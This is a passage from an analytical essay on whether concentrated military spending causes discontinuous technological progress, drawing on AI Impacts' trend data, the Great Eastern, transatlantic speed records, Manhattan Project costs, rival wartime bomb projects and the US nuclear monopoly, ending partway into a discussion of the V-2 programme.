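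The Paris Gun was still a poor weapon. It fired a small shell, wore out its barrels quickly, and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The German army wanted it to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The V-2 rocket later broke the gun's altitude record. It grew out of a German search for long-range weapons after the Treaty of Versailles banned the gun. Every altitude record between the balloons of the nineteenth century and the space rockets of the 1950s therefore seems to have come from the German military. This is some evidence that concentrated military spending produces discontinuous gains, although nobody else was trying very hard to send objects that high.

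The third weapon besides the bomb was the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Grace's list dates it to 1958, but her text and AI Impacts' data both use the date of its successful test, August 1957. The Soviet Union built it first even though, by the usual estimates, the United States was spending more on its military at the time.

Leaving out the bomb, because it prompted the claim about spending, leaves only three weapons. Suppose again, for illustration, that the largest spender had a 35% chance of producing each one if spending mattered, and one chance in seven if it did not. The chance that it produced none of the three would be 27% if spending mattered and 63% if it didn't, so that result would count against the claim. If Britain was the largest spender in 1860, then the largest spender produced one of the three. The chance of that result is 44% if spending mattered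 and 31% if it didn't, which slightly favours the claim. Three cases are too few to test the claim, because the conclusion depends on whether Britain or France had the bigger military budget in a single year.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports a 19-year jump for the British Fairey Delta 2, but it covers only official records by aircraft that could take off under their own power. American rocket planes, which bombers carried aloft and released, had already flown faster. Including them would give the record to the largest spender and might eliminate the Fairey Delta 2's jump.

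Concentration looks more important if it means one sponsor putting an unusual sum into a single object, as happened with the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa. Grace found more than five jumps per trend when the trend measured an object's size, compared with about two overall. A king who wants a pyramid several times taller than any earlier building does not need to pay for buildings of intermediate height first. Most weapons are harder to scale up, and a bigger object is not always more useful. The superconductor is a counterexample, because laboratory physicists achieved a large jump without building anything big.

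### How steady progress sets a sudden record

Records for crossing the Atlantic account for four of the ten largest robust events. They show how a measure can jump even when the underlying technology does not.

Steamships improved gradually. According to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, they took more than ten days to cross in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and by 1909 the record was about 26 knots. Then in June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) puts this 351 years ahead of the trend. That figure implies that ships had been gaining only about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate they would have reached 28 knots by 1919, so the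 arithmetic is roughly:

(106 − 28) ÷ 0.22 ≈ 350 years

Aircraft had made no such leap. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 26 knots, no faster than the liners of 1909. By 1919 the speed of the best transatlantic candidate had quadrupled, a gain of about 9% a year. Range grew far more, from a few hundred feet to the roughly 1,600 miles that the crossing required. If range grew from 800 feet at a constant rate, which is a hypothetical but reasonable assumption, it doubled about every 14 months. An aeroplane in 1918 could then fly about 900 miles, too short a range to cross the Atlantic, so the liners would have kept the record. A year later aeroplanes were only 9% faster, but they could make the crossing, and the record almost quadrupled.

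Slower progress in range would have made this jump larger. If engineers had needed five more years to reach 1,600 miles while speed kept rising by 9% a year, the first crossing would have come in 1924 at about 165 knots, more than 600 years ahead of the trend for ships. Heavy government spending on range would have made the crossing happen earlier and the jump smaller. In cases like this, the size of a jump is a very poor guide to the effort behind it.

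The same thing happened again in 1957. Aircraft had raised the record to 288 knots by 1945, and the R-7 probably averaged about 10,000. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates this jump at around 500 years. The missile's exact speed is uncertain, but that hardly matters, because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engines stop. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest range is:

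range = speed² ÷ gravitational acceleration

A missile with half the speed goes only a quarter as far. According to Grace, a missile needs a forward speed of about 7,000 knots to fly 1,600 miles. The R-7 would have represented a jump of less than a century of progress only if it had flown at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. Any ballistic missile that crossed the ocean in 1957 would therefore have broken the speed record by a wide margin.

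Grace notes that someone who tracked rockets and aircraft separately could have predicted this. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and rockets would reach intercontinental range once they were fast enough. Soviet spending may have determined when the jump came and which country made it first, but it did not determine how large the jump was. By Grace's rough calculation, the jump cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes.

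Competition for the Blue Riband seems to have made progress in crossing times steadier. During those years, only one liner, the *Oregon* in 1884, was at least ten years ahead of the trend. Progress was more uneven later, when fewer people cared about crossing times for their own sake. AI Impacts regards this as weak evidence that neglected measures jump more. The pattern fits Christiano's argument about crowded fields, although aircraft were a newer technology than steamships, which may also explain the unevenness.

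### How the curve changes the jump

The *Great Eastern*, designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. It measured about 23,000 tons by an old British measure of cargo capacity. AI Impacts used the largest Royal Navy ships as a stand-in for all ships, and those were under 4,000 tons. The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend by tonnage and 407 years ahead by weight. Those figures imply that ship size had been doubling only about every 168 years.

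But the growth of warships had been speeding up, and a hyperbola fits it better. On the curve that AI Impacts tried, 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. The curve therefore predicts ships of every size by 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 can be at most 11 years ahead of this curve. The *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 by tonnage, or 13 by weight. *Warrior*'s jump shrinks from 77 years to nine, which is below the survey's minimum.

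Neither curve is satisfactory, because the exponential doesn't account for a clear acceleration and the hyperbola predicts infinitely large ships. In fact, about forty years passed before anyone built a ship that beat the *Great Eastern* on most measures. A forecaster in 1857 could have defended either curve. Grace lists the jump as robust, but it depends heavily on assuming that technologies grow linearly or exponentially.

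Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study, puts the jump in ship length at about 40 years, but uses a different method, counting the years until a longer ship appeared in 1899. Sempere also examined round-the-world travel times. A record-setting flight in 1931 was 11 years ahead of the trend if one counts days saved, and 40 if one counts each halving of the time as equal progress. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead by the first method and 27 by the second.

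The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure. Its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it for use as a cable ship, after which it laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable. Sempere concluded that a single engineer who disregards economic incentives can produce a sizeable jump. Other shipbuilders were probably right not to build ships that large, which may be why none matched its size for four decades.

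### A sample that nobody picked for jumps

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, including condoms, candle making and nuclear weapons. The list's editors presumably weren't thinking about sudden jumps in progress when they compiled it. After some quick reading, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 of the technologies had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He classed 12 of the actual or possible jumps as big, a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

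Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would qualify as large and robust under AI Impacts' rules. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. For technologies that do jump, he estimated the chance of a jump at about 1% a year, ten times AI Impacts' average rate. Most of the difference comes from counting years only from 1750 or later, so that a technology's ancient history doesn't lower the rate. He warned that his interest in jumps might have led him to see too many.

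A researcher from AI Impacts replied that both groups had examined eight of the technologies. AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust, so Sempere's one-third was a reasonable guess. But the researcher added that some of the categories were very broad. Robotics contains dozens of separate trends, and a jump in any one could make the whole field count as having one. The rate for a single trend should therefore be considerably lower.

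Sempere offered his 24% as a correction to the 5% starting estimate from the discussion between Rohin Shah and Bensinger. Shah accepted 24% as a plausible chance that a field will jump at some point in its history, but objected that a jump at one particular moment is much less likely. He then went through the 12 big cases. He said petroleum had jumped only in the amount people used, which nobody had been trying to maximise, and that a better test would be whether heating a home or travelling a long distance suddenly became much easier. He discounted the Wright brothers' aeroplane for much the same reasons as Christiano. He also doubted that the MOSFET, the type of transistor now used in computer chips, had been a jump, because the early ones were slower and less reliable than existing transistors.

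Shah did accept several cases of discontinuous progress, including printing, nuclear weapons and spaceflight. He thought printing had jumped partly because so little effort had gone into improving it. By his rough figures, Europeans were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year when the press arrived, using about 25,000 person-years of labour, and only a tiny fraction of that labour can have gone into finding better methods. Nuclear weapons and spaceflight, in contrast, had taken enormous effort and heavy spending.

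Radar is the case in the sample most relevant to military spending. Sempere wrote that engineers went through several versions during the Second World War, each less bad than the last, and that "massive, parallel, state funding" made progress fast enough to count as a jump. Shah replied that believers in gradual progress expect exactly this, since more effort should bring more progress. The two largely agree about what happened. In the AI Impacts survey's terms, a series of improving versions looks more like a change in the growth rate than a single step, and Sempere did not measure radar against an earlier trend. Radar is therefore good evidence that government funding can speed up progress, but much weaker evidence that it can produce a discontinuity.

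By a rough count, four of Sempere's 12 big cases owed much to state or military budgets: nuclear weapons, radar, spaceflight and, at least in their later stages, rockets. Most of the others, such as aluminium, radio and the car, owed more to private inventors and companies. The military share is close to that in the AI Impacts table, though Sempere chose his technologies quite differently.

### Surveys of weapons alone

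A survey restricted to weapons would be a better test, and the US Army paid for an early one, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964). Trevor Dupuy, a retired army colonel and military historian, directed it. The survey supported a series of 45 classified studies of tactical nuclear weapons, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (2017). The 1964 report covers the fourth century BC to the end of the Korean War and examines each great advance in lethality, where the advance came from, and how long armies took to apply it.

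The army defined lethality as a weapon's inherent capacity to kill people or disable equipment in a given period. The definition, which the Dupuy Institute quotes, covers range, rate of fire, accuracy, the radius of the weapon's effects and its mobility on the battlefield. Dupuy's team turned this into the Theoretical Lethality Index, which compared weapons with one another, and the Operational Lethality Index, which was for comparing them across history.

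A combined score reflects what an army wants better than any single feature does. The Paris Gun would score very well on range but badly on accuracy and rate of fire, so its jump should look much smaller on a combined score. But a study of great advances, like a list of suspected jumps, can't show how rare such advances are. Lethality scores also can't show whether money caused the advances unless someone compares them with military budgets.

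Dupuy also noticed that soldiers spread out as weapons grew deadlier from the seventeenth century onwards, which he attributed mainly to fear. Records of battles between 1600 and 1982 show casualty rates falling even as weapons became vastly more destructive. A sudden rise in the damage a weapon could do to a packed formation may therefore have had a much smaller effect on a real battle, at least once the enemy had learned to disperse.

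In 2018 Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, published forecasts that graded many kinds of military technology by whether he expected moderate, high or revolutionary change between 2020 and 2040. He gave the top grade mainly to computing and robotics, and expected much slower change in areas such as ships and engines. These grades are expert judgements about whole fields, with no past trend to measure a jump against, so they can't be added to AI Impacts' count. They do suggest that heavy military spending on a technology doesn't guarantee rapid change, since armed forces spend vast sums on ships and aircraft, while commercial companies have paid for much of the progress in computing.

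## The atomic bomb as a test case

The surveys contain only a handful of weapons, and the atomic bomb made by far the biggest jump of any of them. Historians have also documented it unusually well, down to the monthly accounts. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats the war years as something of a natural experiment, because five major powers tried to build a bomb and only one succeeded before the war ended. (Toby Ord is a philosopher who was then at the University of Oxford.)

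### From fission to Hiroshima

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. Enrico Fermi's team had split uranium in 1934 but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret. After the news of fission broke in January 1939, three other physicists worked it out independently within about a week. By the end of April the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

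The American government started slowly. A letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein led President Roosevelt to set up a uranium committee in October 1939, but over the next three years the programme spent only $15 million. Britain was ahead on theory. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working there, estimated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Their estimate was far too low, but earlier ones had run to many tons. In July 1941 a British committee known as MAUD reported that a bomb was feasible. The head of the American programme filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant later flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had responded.

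Serious spending began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project got top priority. Over the next three years the project cost more than a hundred times as much as it had in the previous three. By Ord's figures, it spent 51% of the total in 1944, about $930 million or 0.4% of American GDP. In June of that year it employed about 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009) puts the peak year at 1% of federal spending. By the end of August 1945 the project had cost $1.83 billion, enough to pay for nine days of the American war effort.

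Most of this money went on producing uranium-235 and plutonium, not on designing bombs. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, not counting the work on bomber aircraft. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which mainly enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion, and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State cost $390 million, together 84% of the total. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million, and other research cost about the same.

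The atomic bomb cost far more than anyone had planned. The original American estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to Stine, and the final bill by 1946 was $2.2 billion. The MAUD committee had estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than forty times that. This only partly supports Grace's suggestion that governments spend heavily because they expect a jump. Officials did expect a very powerful weapon, but they committed to a much cheaper project than the one they eventually paid for.

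The project tested a plutonium device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium bomb hit Nagasaki three days later.

### The American share of arms spending

Economic histories of the war can be used to check Christiano's two estimates, that the United States accounted for 35% of world munitions spending and the Manhattan Project for a couple of percent of the total. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reprints estimates of combat munitions output by Raymond Goldsmith, a former official of the US War Production Board. They cover the United States, Canada, Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan, in billions of dollars at 1944 American prices. The shares in the last column are calculated from his figures.

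| Year | United States | Other five countries | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–39 (yearly average) | 0.3 | 4.9 | 6% |
| 1940 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 9% |
| 1941 | 4.5 | 23.5 | 16% |
| 1942 | 20 | 33 | 38% |
| 1943 | 38 | 44.5 | 46% |
| 1944 | 42 | 51.5 | 45% |

Over the whole decade the American share was 36%, so Christiano's 35% is about right for that period. For 1943 and 1944, when the Manhattan Project was spending most heavily, it is too low. His original remark about outspending the rest of the world, which he took back, was closer to the truth for those two years. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* likewise describes American munitions output at its peak, in late 1943 and early 1944, as almost equal to that of all allies and enemies combined. (Goldsmith's estimates leave out smaller producers such as Italy, which makes the American share look slightly too high.)

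The project's spending in 1944 equaled 2.2% of American munitions output and 1% of the combined output of all six countries. Christiano's "couple of percent" is correct if he meant the American total.

The earlier years in the table are a problem for his argument. In 1941, when American officials began to take the bomb seriously, the United States was producing only 16% of the six countries' munitions. In the illustration with seven powers, if that share had been its chance of being first, an American bomb would have been barely more likely than if spending made no difference. With the 1944 share, it would have been about three times as likely. The result depends on which year one picks, and his argument gives no basis for choosing.

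Germany is a bigger problem for the claim. Between 1935 and 1939 it produced 46% of the six countries' munitions, the same share as the United States in 1943. A German chemist discovered fission at the end of that period, and the German army had a nuclear project within months. Yet Germany never came close to a bomb. Its 46% was worth only about $2.4 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the United States in 1943. The absolute size of the budget probably mattered more than the share, because a country that makes $38 billion worth of weapons in a year can risk a billion on something that may not work.

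The war caused both American arms production and the bomb project to expand enormously from 1942, so their simultaneous growth is weak evidence that one caused the other.

### The jump by weight

AI Impacts measured explosives by their relative effectiveness, which is the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of weight of the explosive. Gunpowder, from around the year 800, scored about 0.5. The best chemical explosive by 1942 was hexanitrobenzene, at about 1.8. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, scored about 4,500.

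On an exponential trend, the calculation goes roughly like this:

doublings before the bomb = log₂(1.8 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 1.85, in about 1,140 years

time per doubling = 1,140 ÷ 1.85 ≈ 616 years

doublings achieved by the bomb = log₂(4,500 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 11.3

size in years = 11.3 × 616 ≈ 7,000

Explosives had doubled in power about 1.8 times in over a thousand years, and then doubled more than eleven times in a single step. The estimate of how long that step would have taken at the earlier rate depends on approximate inputs. Rounding 1.8 up to 2, for example, lowers it to about 6,300 years.

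Unlike the *Great Eastern*'s jump, this one depends little on the choice of curve. AI Impacts also tried a linear trend and an exponential one that ignores gunpowder, and each gave a jump of more than three thousand years. A straight line from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene would make the jump about four million years, because relative effectiveness had risen by only about 0.001 a year. No plausible continuation of the old trend reaches a relative effectiveness of 4,500.

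If anything, 7,000 years is an underestimate, because it is based on the weight of the entire nuclear bomb but only the explosive filling of conventional ones. Ord says plutonium alone is about three million times as powerful as TNT, which would be a jump of nearly 13,000 years by the same method. The lower figure is more useful because an aircraft has to carry the whole bomb.

The pace of progress also changed. By 1960, the best explosive was five million times as powerful as TNT (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). That was another ten doublings in fifteen years, mostly because of the hydrogen bomb.

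### The jump by cost

The first atomic bombs, however, delivered less energy per dollar than conventional explosives. AI Impacts estimated that one more bomb of the Fat Man type cost about $25 million, or $335 million in 2014 dollars. At 20,000 tons of TNT equivalent per bomb, that is about $16,800 a ton. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500, and enough ammonium nitrate to release the same energy cost about $5,600. Dividing the cost of the whole project among the nine bombs built by the summer of 1946 raises the bomb's figure to $111,000 a ton.

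These numbers are rough. The $25 million comes from a story in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before take-off, whether he knew what the bomb had cost. The prices of conventional explosives come from congressional hearings around the end of the First World War and leave out casings and fuses. Better data could close the gap between $10,500 and $16,800, or reverse it. But Ord calculates that the uranium bomb's operating costs alone came to $97 million per bomb. With a yield of about 13,000 tons and the same adjustment for inflation, that is around $100,000 a ton, almost ten times the price of TNT.

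AI Impacts could not express any of this as years of previous progress, because it found no long series of prices for earlier explosives. A large jump in cost-effectiveness is still unlikely, because nuclear explosives were probably no cheaper than conventional ones.

Delivery may be different, because an atomic raid needed far fewer aircraft. In his 2018 post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compared costs per death. He used a figure of about $10,000 for conventional firebombing, from a thesis that gave it in pounds, and assumed about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb. With Ord's estimate of the project's total cost, the two bombs come to about $9,000 per death. By the end of the war, the atomic bomb had therefore cost about as much per death as firebombing, with all its development costs included.

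Christiano estimated that by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred bombs, atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper per death than conventional bombing. By his account, nuclear weapons took about four years to build and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives. He compared those eight years with the twenty the world economy then took to double. Cost-effectiveness improved very quickly, but over several years of factory production rather than in one step.

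One commenter objected to counting dollars and tons at all, because those measures make a single mission look interchangeable with a long bombing campaign, and suggested measuring the time needed to destroy each target. That would not necessarily show a jump either. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people in a day, so the atomic bomb mainly reduced the number of aircraft and crews needed.

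Energy per kilogram therefore jumped, energy per dollar stayed roughly level, and the cost of destroying a city fell quickly but gradually. Grace had guessed this pattern.

### Physics, luck and money

The jump in explosive power by weight was so large because nuclear sources hold far more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, with nothing in between. According to Grace, TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel listed, stores 142. The weakest nuclear source listed, the radioactive decay of tritium, gives over 580,000, and uranium fission gives about 80 million.

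Complete fission would therefore release about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. Fat Man released 4,500 times as much as TNT, which is almost 4,000 times less than complete fission would. A bomb with a hundredth of Fat Man's energy per kilogram would still have had 25 times that of the best chemical explosive, equal to nearly 2,900 years of progress on the old trend. Even a very poorly engineered fission bomb could therefore have been one of the largest discontinuities in history.

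Grace gave two slightly different accounts of the role of critical mass. In her post on causes, she argued that it ruled out a weak first bomb. In an earlier post, she had argued that the threshold explains only a tiny part of the jump, since even if nuclear weapons had improved gradually from nothing after 1938, they would have made about a thousand years of progress in each of the seven years to 1945. The two arguments are compatible because the energy gap determined how much more powerful explosives would become, while critical mass determined whether the increase came in one step or over a few years.

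The claim about feeble weapons also needs qualifying. One commenter pointed out that a badly made bomb can fizzle at much less than full power, and that the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon with a yield of only 10 tons of TNT. Another answered that Grace had probably meant energy per kilogram. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it still released some 400 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. The second commenter also asked whether a weak bomb would have been much easier for the United States to make. If it was almost as hard, nobody would have had reason to make one. Yudkowsky remarked in the 2021 discussions that there was no "preatomic bomb".

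The bomb was developed so quickly because fission was discovered late. Until shortly before the war, even physicists mostly thought a bomb was impossible, and no government had considered building one and decided it cost too much. As soon as governments took the idea seriously, it seemed to deserve a huge investment. This history counts against the theory that people take up a project when it is barely worth doing, which Grace noted the bomb seems to fit because it was powerful but extremely expensive. If Fermi's team had recognised fission in 1934, work might have begun on peacetime budgets, but the bomb would still have been thousands of times more powerful than TNT.

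It is harder to say how much of the expense was unavoidable. The project built two kinds of bomb, and Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. The plutonium bomb cost about $560 million, or 30% of the project's spending, counting Hanford, the pilot plant at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and the other research. That figure leaves out overheads and some materials, but it suggests that well over half of the money was not strictly necessary.

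Nobody could have known this in 1942. Plutonium needed a design that crushes the material inwards with precisely shaped explosives, and Ord thinks the Americans might have abandoned it if they had foreseen how difficult this would be. They did give up on uranium centrifuges, which small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got working after the war with engineering techniques that already existed. Those centrifuges were about fifty times as efficient as other enrichment methods. With perfect foresight, a government might have built a bomb for much less than $560 million.

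The rest of the money bought speed and insurance. Grace suggested that this could explain why atomic and conventional bombing cost about the same. If a weapon is a bargain, a country at war has reason to keep paying for earlier delivery until the weapon is no longer a bargain. On this account, the bomb was expensive because it was so powerful, and the spending did not add to its power. Grace called her explanation speculative, and it is hard to test, but it fits the evidence that a slower project could have been much cheaper.

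She was left with one real coincidence, that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history. Without the war, the same physics would probably have led to a smaller and slower programme.

### The rival projects

The other four wartime projects help to separate money from the rest. The details in the table are from Ord.

| Country | Wartime effort | Main obstacles | First bomb |
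|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ahead of everyone on theory in 1940–41 | Too little spare industry; scientists joined the American project | 1952 |
| Germany | Secret project from April 1939, given low priority from 1942 | Mistakes about reactors; sabotage; loss of scientists | None |
| Japan | About 100 researchers from 1941 | Shortage of uranium; only moderate political support | None |
| Soviet Union | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 | German invasion; shortage of uranium; mistakes about reactors | 1949 |

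Britain is the clearest case of a country held back by resources. Its scientists knew how a uranium bomb would work before the Americans did, and told them that it needed fast neutrons, which the American programme had overlooked for two years. But Britain could not spare the industrial capacity to make the material for a bomb while fighting the war.

Germany's failure to build a bomb had less to do with money. It spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have paid for a bomb programme of some size. Its physicists understood by July 1940 that plutonium could be used in a bomb, and in April 1942 they got more neutrons out of an experimental reactor than they put in, three months before the Americans did.

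A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. Graphite works well, but the Germans ruled it out early after a faulty measurement, perhaps caused by an impure sample. That left heavy water, which came from a single Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The Germans also stacked their uranium in layers, although separate lumps arranged in a lattice work much better. They didn't try a lattice until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

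Well-funded projects also made such mistakes, and the British made the same one about graphite. The American project could survive its errors because it was paying for several methods at once. When centrifuges failed, it still had other ways to enrich uranium, as well as plutonium. Nelson's model describes this advantage of parallel funding. Funding several methods increases the chance of getting a bomb by a given date, but it doesn't affect how powerful the bomb is.

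Money could not quickly fix the shortage of scientists. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work appeared in the literature before 1933 emigrated after the Nazis came to power, and several of them worked on the Allied bomb. Scientific work took only 8% of the Manhattan Project's budget, but the project depended on it more than that share suggests. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. Groves called British assistance helpful but not vital, but he also wrote that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

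The Soviet project shows how quickly a poorer country could follow. It was tiny until the war ended, expanded greatly after Hiroshima, and tested a bomb in August 1949. This speed does not prove that the bomb was easy to build, because the project had outside help. Soviet spies had obtained thousands of pages of documents, which historians often credit with saving one to two years, and uranium captured in Germany brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about another year. Hiroshima had also removed the biggest doubt, which was whether a bomb would work. Ord compares the wartime decision to an auction in which every bidder pays and only a high enough bid wins anything. Before 1945 no government knew how much it would have to spend, or whether it could build a bomb at all.

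### A tenth of the money

If the American government had given the project a tenth of its actual budget, it would have had about $183 million. Research and design cost about $144 million, which would have left some $40 million for factories. Hanford alone cost nearly ten times that, so the scientists would have had a bomb design but no fissile material. If the British estimate of $20 million for a uranium plant had been correct, the same budget would have been more than enough. Whether a tenth of the budget would have sufficed therefore depended on the minimum cost of building a bomb, which nobody knew in advance.

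A government might have kept spending after the $183 million ran out. At about $60 million a year, a tenth of the actual rate, the $560 million plutonium route would have taken a little over nine years from September 1942, which puts the first bomb in about 1952.

The formula for returns to research spending gives a range around this date. The main phase of the project lasted 34 months. With a tenth of the money and λ at 0.5, it would have taken about 3.2 times as long and finished in 1951. The first bomb would have come in 1947 if λ is 0.2, and in 1971 if λ is 1. These dates are little more than guesses. The formula ignores thresholds, and the calculation for plutonium assumes that a poorly funded project would have picked the right method from the start. A project that could afford only one method might have spent years on one that did not work.

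Spending had almost no effect on how far the bomb stood above the trend, since even a delay of 26 years would have reduced the jump by less than half a percent. But it greatly affected who had the bomb in 1945. With such a delay, the Second World War would have ended without the bomb, and some other country might have built it first.

### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, a lead of four years and six weeks. Christiano had guessed that a four-year lead would give a decisive strategic advantage, though he asked people who knew the history better to correct him.

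The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, argued in the late 1940s, as a consultant to RAND, that the United States should use its advantage to wage a preventive war against the Soviet Union. If anyone proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. He reasoned that the Soviet Union was certain to get the bomb, and that a much more destructive war would follow once it had an arsenal.

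For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had few bombs to attack with. According to figures that AI Impacts cites, it had built nine by the end of its Pacific tests in the summer of 1946 and had exploded five, leaving four. If each of those four had killed 100,000 people, they would have killed 400,000 in total. Conventional bombing killed roughly that many civilians in Germany, which kept fighting until Allied armies overran it.

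A commenter on Christiano's post, citing the journalist Eric Schlosser, put the 1948 US stockpile at barely a dozen weapons, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance. Figures that the US government later declassified are higher, at around 50, though crews still had to assemble the bombs before use. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 1967 peak of 31,255 warheads given in Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010).

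The bombs also had to reach their targets. According to Brookings, the wartime programme had modified just 46 B-29 bombers to support the project. Commenters pointed out that the B-29 was slow compared with the jet fighters both sides were introducing. A single bomber had met almost no resistance over Japan in August 1945, but Soviet defenders would have been watching for one.

Other objections concern what would have happened after an American strike. The Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in reply. The United States did not have enough bombs to stop it, and would have had none left if it had used the whole stockpile in the first strike. Much of the Soviet nuclear programme was at secret sites that the Americans could not have found. American officials also did not know how long the monopoly would last, and many expected it to last much longer than it did. In 1949 an American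 military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attacks would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by themselves make the country surrender.

Some commenters still thought the advantage was decisive. One argued that victory in the Second World War meant making a government give up, and that a few successful missions against a capital and the main arms factories might have achieved that. On this view, even a dozen working bombs would have been enough in 1948 if American industry had stayed on a war footing and the Soviets had lost the Western supplies their air force had relied on. Japan's surrender six days after the second bomb gives this some support. But Japan was already losing badly, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. Ord considers it unclear whether the Soviet attack alone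 would have been enough to force a surrender.

The sceptics have the stronger case, at least up to 1948. Their opponents must assume that the bombers would have got through, that the bombs would have worked and that the Soviet government would have given in after losses smaller than those it had just survived. The American position improved quickly in the last year or so of the monopoly as the factories turned out more bombs. The question will probably stay open, since no American government launched such an attack, partly because killing millions without provocation would have been politically unacceptable.

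Another commenter doubted that four years was an unusually short lead for a decisive advantage, arguing that four years of progress in fighter aircraft, tanks or code-breaking, given to one side, would also have changed the outcome of the Second World War. That is plausible for a country already at war with its factories running. If so, the bomb was less exceptional as a source of military power than as an explosive. The Americans had a weapon thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but for at least three years they had too few bombs, and too few ways to deliver them, to dictate terms to their main rival.

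## Other crash programmes, successful and failed

The atomic bomb is famous because it worked. Suppose governments had run twenty crash programmes, and two had produced enormous jumps. A historian who studied only those two would find exceptional spending before each jump, but couldn't tell whether such spending works one time in ten or every time.

A fairer test selects programmes by their funding or priority and then examines the results. Ten such programmes, from the 1930s to the 2000s, are a reasonable start but not a random sample. Historians write more about weapons that worked, and some cancelled secret projects have left little trace, so the ten probably make crash programmes look more successful than they are. The three clear failures are all American, perhaps because the United States publishes more about its failures than the Soviet Union did.

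### A rocket and a bomber

The German V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. According to Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, the army officer Walter Dornberger set its requirements in 1936 as a range of 270 kilometres and a one-ton warhead. That was twice the range and a hundred times the payload of the Paris Gun. Karl Becker, who had started the army's rocket research, had worked on that gun.

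When war broke out in September 1939, the head of the army ordered Dornberger's team to have the V-2 missile ready by September 1941 instead of 1943. Two months later Hitler cut the project's steel from 6,000 tons a month to 2,000. In his memoirs, Dornberger blames Hitler's doubts for years of delay, but Neufeld thinks they delayed the missile by only a few months. They mainly slowed the building of a factory that would otherwise have been finished long before the missile was ready to be made there. The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942 but was not ready for production as a weapon until 1944, mostly because it was so hard to build. It entered combat three years after the army's 1941 deadline.

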